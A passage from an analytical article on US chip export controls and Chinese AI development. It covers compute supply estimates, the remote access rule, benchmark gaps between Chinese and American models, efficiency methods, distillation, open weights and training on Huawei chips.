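2. The chip divides this job among its processing units, so the number of units determines where each random number ends up. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.
3. Training changes most of the numbers, but a few survive, for example those for words that never appeared in the training data.
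4. The researchers look for the starting value and the number of units that reproduce the survivors.

*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in the tests a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

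This is strong evidence of which chips created the starting numbers but weaker evidence of which chips did the training. A developer could switch hardware in between, though there is little obvious reason to. The researchers say their study does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

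American officials have alleged that Chinese AI companies use both smuggled chips and chips located abroad. One official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, The Decoder reports. In July the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Blackwell chips and of using others in Thailand.

The researchers also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells altogether, though they have little confidence in that number. At about 2.3 H100s each, this comes to

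12,000 × 2.3 ≈ 28,000 H100-equivalents

or about 2% of the capacity that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent. Developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving users, but a final training run can evidently fit into a small part of the supply.

### China's computing power by source

The table gives amounts in H100-equivalents. The first row is the 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025, minus the H20s. The H200 figure is a rough inference from Nvidia's reported sales.

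| Source | Central estimate | Range | Date | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before the bans, and Chinese-made chips | 1 million | – | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| H20s | 220,000 | – | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| H200s sold to Chinese customers | 64,000 | – | August to October 2026 | Nvidia's accounts |
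| Huawei's new chips | 880,000 | – | All of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Rental abroad | 1.2 million | 670,000–9 million | November 2026 (range: May) | ChinaTalk, King |

The table's rows add up to about 4 million. IFP's total in October 2026 was 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. The table leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and the output of Huawei's Chinese competitors, which may explain the difference.

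Other totals vary widely. In April ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million by counting supply, and was confident only that this was within a factor of ten. A separate ChinaTalk analysis reached the same number by working out how many chips China's models would need. It found a minimum of 558,000 and assumed that the whole stock was 20% in use:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

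If 40% were in use, the answer would be 1.4 million, so the match between the two methods may be partly coincidence. ChinaTalk's newer figures imply a total of about 6 million in November, double the April number, but much of the increase may come from its new model rather than new chips.

### What the remote access rule could remove

Before the rule, IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It expected rented computing power to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the total, and American-designed chips to supply about 65% of all the computing power. IFP put the smuggled share in 2027 at 7%, or about 600,000. The current smuggled share of a fifth implies a larger amount, about 900,000, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

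Most of the rented capacity in this forecast does not exist yet, and the rule can block it more easily than it can end current contracts, because BIS controls the supply of new chips. The chips in Johor are already running, and BIS can only threaten to cut off their operators' future deliveries. BIS had already kept 1.1 million H200s from ByteDance's and Alibaba's own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled the capacity that Chinese companies use abroad.

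ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China reaches a given level of computing power in large clusters. It estimates a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops. The rule would have to stop roughly half of that capacity to cause the six-month delay in the piece's title.

Whether it can do so depends first on BIS, which has not published its criteria for granting licences. The exemption for recommender systems could be a large gap. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and ByteDance can plausibly say that it uses much of its computing power to rank videos. ChinaTalk also thinks the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told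 Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Developers would also look for replacements. Losing rental, a cheap and apparently legal alternative to smuggled chips, would make smuggling more attractive, just as BIS is tightening licences for the countries that smugglers use most. Even if the rule removed nine-tenths of the rented chips, the remaining 120,000 H100-equivalents would be over four times what the five training runs in DePue's study may have needed. The shortage would affect experiments, serving users and training larger models more than it would affect runs like those.

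The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the largest potential replacement for the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, equal to about half of it. They could reach mainland data centres if Beijing admitted them and Nvidia resumed the sales it halted in November.

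## What the controls have done to AI development

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are only months behind. The controls may have widened this gap in model performance, pushed Chinese developers to get more out of their chips, or both. The gap is fairly easy to measure with test scores, but its causes are harder to establish.

### The gap since DeepSeek's R1

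When the chip controls began in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead in AI (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). After DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, in January 2025, people began to estimate the US lead in months.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, the best model has come from an American developer at every point since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

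The most quoted ranking is the Intelligence Index of the research company Artificial Analysis. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, scored 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). But Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index's tests, so the scores are a poor guide to how the gap has changed.

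Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoids this problem by using a second Artificial Analysis index whose scale does not change. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December 2026, 29 days after its release, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Chinese developers' lag looks smallest when measured on release day.

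In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. By September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Its score also fell to 44, but only because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Fable 5 scored 50 on the new tests, according to an announcement archived by the newsletter The Code, so its lead over Kimi K3 grew from three points to six although neither model had changed.

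### What "months behind" measures

Most of these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's current score. Estimating how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American score requires a forecast, so it is less certain.

The two differ when one side improves faster. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 10:

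backward gap: 8 ÷ 16 × 12 = 6 months

forward gap: 8 ÷ 10 × 12 ≈ 10 months

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated in July how far Chinese models trailed American ones. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier. But the paper projected that, if the trend at the time continued, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after it was announced.

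The choice of tests matters as much. scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, both of which K3 does well. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each test and includes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

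Chinese models also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Ihle suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

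The gap varies by skill, too. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 81 against Claude Opus 4.8's 85 on command-line tasks, but 13 against 26 on long programming tasks, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. That estimate covers only cyber skills, though Ahmed treats it as a general gap. For general capability, Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance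 from just four months ago*.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American developers also spend longer on safety testing, which would make the real gap wider than the gap between released models.

Test scores do not measure how useful customers find a model, and Chinese developers have gained more in usefulness than the number of months suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

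Most of the late-2026 evidence is consistent with Chinese models matching the general capability that leading US models had three to six months earlier, though the gap is wider on private tests. Chinese developers therefore caught up considerably while the controls were tightening. The controls did not stop them, but Chinese developers might have caught up further with all the chips they wanted.

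### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, is the best-known example of Chinese developers saving computing power. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia had designed for China. The run took about 2.79 million chip-hours:

2,790,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 57 days

This leaves out the earlier experiments, which DeepSeek did not count.

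V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token (a word or part of one). As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5%, for any one token. This gives the developer much of the benefit of a very large model with the computation of a smaller one, though the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory.

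Compressed attention saves memory when the model reads or writes long texts. To produce each new token, a model consults numbers it has stored for every earlier one. V3 stores a compressed version that takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released the same year, needs about 516. For a text of 100,000 tokens:

100,000 × 70 kilobytes = 7 gigabytes

100,000 × 516 kilobytes ≈ 52 gigabytes

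This helps most where fast memory is scarce, as it is in China.

DeepSeek also trained V3 at low precision, doing most multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the then-usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which can ruin a training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by scaling numbers in small groups and keeping the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

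Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 trillion trillion operations, a fifth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed two years earlier. R1 still scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with 139 to GPT-4's 126.

Scarcity did not produce most of these ideas. Google researchers were building large mixtures of experts in 2017, and Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic to its chips for customers everywhere. American developers also train efficiently when they want to. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which took slightly more computing power to train than R1 and got almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI was not as short of chips as DeepSeek, but it still had a reason to build a smaller model, which costs any company less to run.

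Some of DeepSeek's choices trace back to the controls. Its engineers avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model between chips because the H800's slow links made it inefficient. They would have had less reason to avoid it with H100s.

Research papers offer weaker evidence. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms such as "pruning" and "low-bit". After the October 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on several ways of saving computing power grew relative to the number of American ones. But these are counts, not shares of each country's AI papers, so they could reflect growth in Chinese publishing on every AI topic rather than a change in priorities. ChatGPT also came out less than two months after the controls and made large, expensive models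 a popular subject everywhere.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Exame, say that export controls led Chinese developers to a smaller and more economical approach, but Moonshot built a very large model, Kimi K3, when it could rent enough chips abroad. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. It cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's July tests, about three times GLM-5.2's $0.32 and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04.

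The controls probably made Chinese developers adopt efficient methods sooner and work harder on them. These methods help them make better use of a limited supply of chips but give them little lasting advantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can apply them on far more chips.

### Open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the best American models remain closed. Alibaba released over 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot have since become more open. Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls encouraged this openness, since developers who fear losing access to foreign technology will value models they can run and adapt themselves.

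Jin and colleagues tested the idea on GitHub, where programmers share code. To build on someone else's project, or repository, a programmer makes a copy called a fork. They compared weekly forks before and after four American measures: the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories. Afterwards, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers they linked to China and by 0.012 among those they linked to the United States. The Chinese rise is small in absolute terms, about one extra fork per repository every seven weeks.

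Jin and colleagues rightly present the result as an association. They use a crude method to tell the countries apart, counting a fork as Chinese if it happened up to hour 17 of the day and as American if it happened later. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" period covers three-quarters of the day, including European office hours and the morning in New York. The longer period would have a larger rise even if programmers everywhere reacted alike, though probably not one 12 times as large.

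Other events may also have caused the increase. The image generator Stable Diffusion became freely available two weeks after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Each release gave programmers a reason unrelated to chip policy to copy AI code.

Chinese support for open software is also older than the chip controls. Jin and colleagues cite a 2015 government strategy, which encouraged open innovation, and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which promoted open-source communities. Commercial motives matter as well. A company with few foreign customers can win users by giving its model away, and Meta published its Llama models without facing any export controls. Publishing does have an advantage when chips are scarce, because foreign users run the model on their own hardware.

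American restrictions on models may have increased demand for Chinese open-weight models. On 12 June 2026 Washington barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, and the next day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, whose weights nobody can withdraw. In August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and the figure counts usage rather than revenue. When the Linux Foundation measured revenue in 2025, most of it went to closed models.

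Chip controls also affect users of open-weight models. Mozilla suggests running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so a government that wants to run the model itself must still find a chip supplier.

### The delays of late 2026

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that two of China's leading developers faced delays (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not finished it. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027.

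Besides the chip rules, Reuters's sources blame American defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation can replace some computing power. To improve a model's reasoning, a developer normally has it attempt each problem many times and keeps the attempts that succeed. A developer with access to a better model can collect good solutions from it and skip much of that work.

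Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations that month. Beijing rejected them and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's design.

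If the accusations are right, distillation explains some of the narrowing of the gap that people credit to Chinese efficiency, though nobody has shown how much. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 Chinese models' scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones, despite the American advantage in computing power. Distillation might account for this, but followers also have an easier job than leaders because they can see which methods work.

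The remote access rule can hardly be the main reason Z.ai missed a November release, because it took effect only on 19 November and existing providers have until February to obtain licences. One of Reuters's sources attributes the missed release partly to better defences against distillation, and expects the chip rule to push the release back to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The chip rule may matter more for Moonshot, because the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported. But the forecast of a year or more between releases assumes a complete loss of overseas access, which has not happened. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, and BIS may still license some of its providers. According to one of the sources, the company has also partly got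 around the distillation defences by switching from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to Google's and Meta's.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the chip rule and defences against distillation affect different stages of model development. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, needs the most computing power, so the chip rule mainly threatens new flagship models. Defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, so they should slow the smaller updates between flagships. If those updates keep arriving on time in 2027 while new flagships are delayed, the chip rule will look like the more important cause.

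Z.ai's other recent release complicates this test. On 23 November the company launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, a developer short of chips can postpone a flagship model and fall less far behind than the delay suggests.

### Training on Huawei's chips

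Chinese developers could avoid the rental limits by training on domestic chips, but training on them is harder than running a finished model. A finished model can run on separate groups of chips, each serving its own users. In training, thousands of chips work together on one model, so if one fails, the whole run may stop and restart from the last saved copy.

This happens often even on good hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days:

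54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between interruptions

Weaker chips lead to more frequent interruptions from chip failures, because the same work requires more chips. An average Huawei chip has about 60% of an H100's rated performance, so matching a system of about 16,000 H100s would take about 27,000 Huawei chips. If each chip failed as often as an H100, interruptions would come every 1.9 hours.

Training on Huawei's chips is still possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But Huawei's engineers knew the hardware better than any customer could, and DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips failed even with their help.

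Paul Triolo, the consultant who favours narrower controls, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western developers' systems. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks moving to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to controls. Developers that adapted early would then have an advantage over those, like Moonshot, that relied on renting.

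### Whether a larger lead makes it easier to slow down

Some supporters of the controls want a larger lead over China so that American developers can be more careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, which would give democracies time to develop AI more safely. Anthropic also competes with the developers that tighter controls would hold back.

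If American developers stopped improving their models for a year, how soon China overtook them would depend on the forward gap, which is the time Chinese developers would need to reach the current frontier. In July, scaling01 put that gap at 11 months. A backward gap of five months therefore does not mean that China would overtake them within five months. Chinese developers might take even longer than 11 months if part of their progress depends on learning from new American models, because there would be none during the pause.

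Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that any US lead over China would feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how big it should be, and none had a clear answer. The United States has been months ahead on every broad measure, yet Americans still talk as if China were about to win.

Qian thinks this is because people keep finding other Chinese advantages to worry about. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If people find a new worry each time evidence resolves the last one, they can always cite the need to "get ahead first" as a reason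 not to slow down.

Recent history partly supports Qian. American developers have been four to 14 months ahead since 2023 and have not slowed down together in that time. But for much of that period few of them thought a slowdown was necessary, so the record does not show what they would do with a similar lead if they became more worried about safety. Amodei could also reply that a lead makes a slowdown possible without guaranteeing one. Governments and companies would still have to agree in advance on how large a lead is enough and what they would do once they had it. They have not done so.
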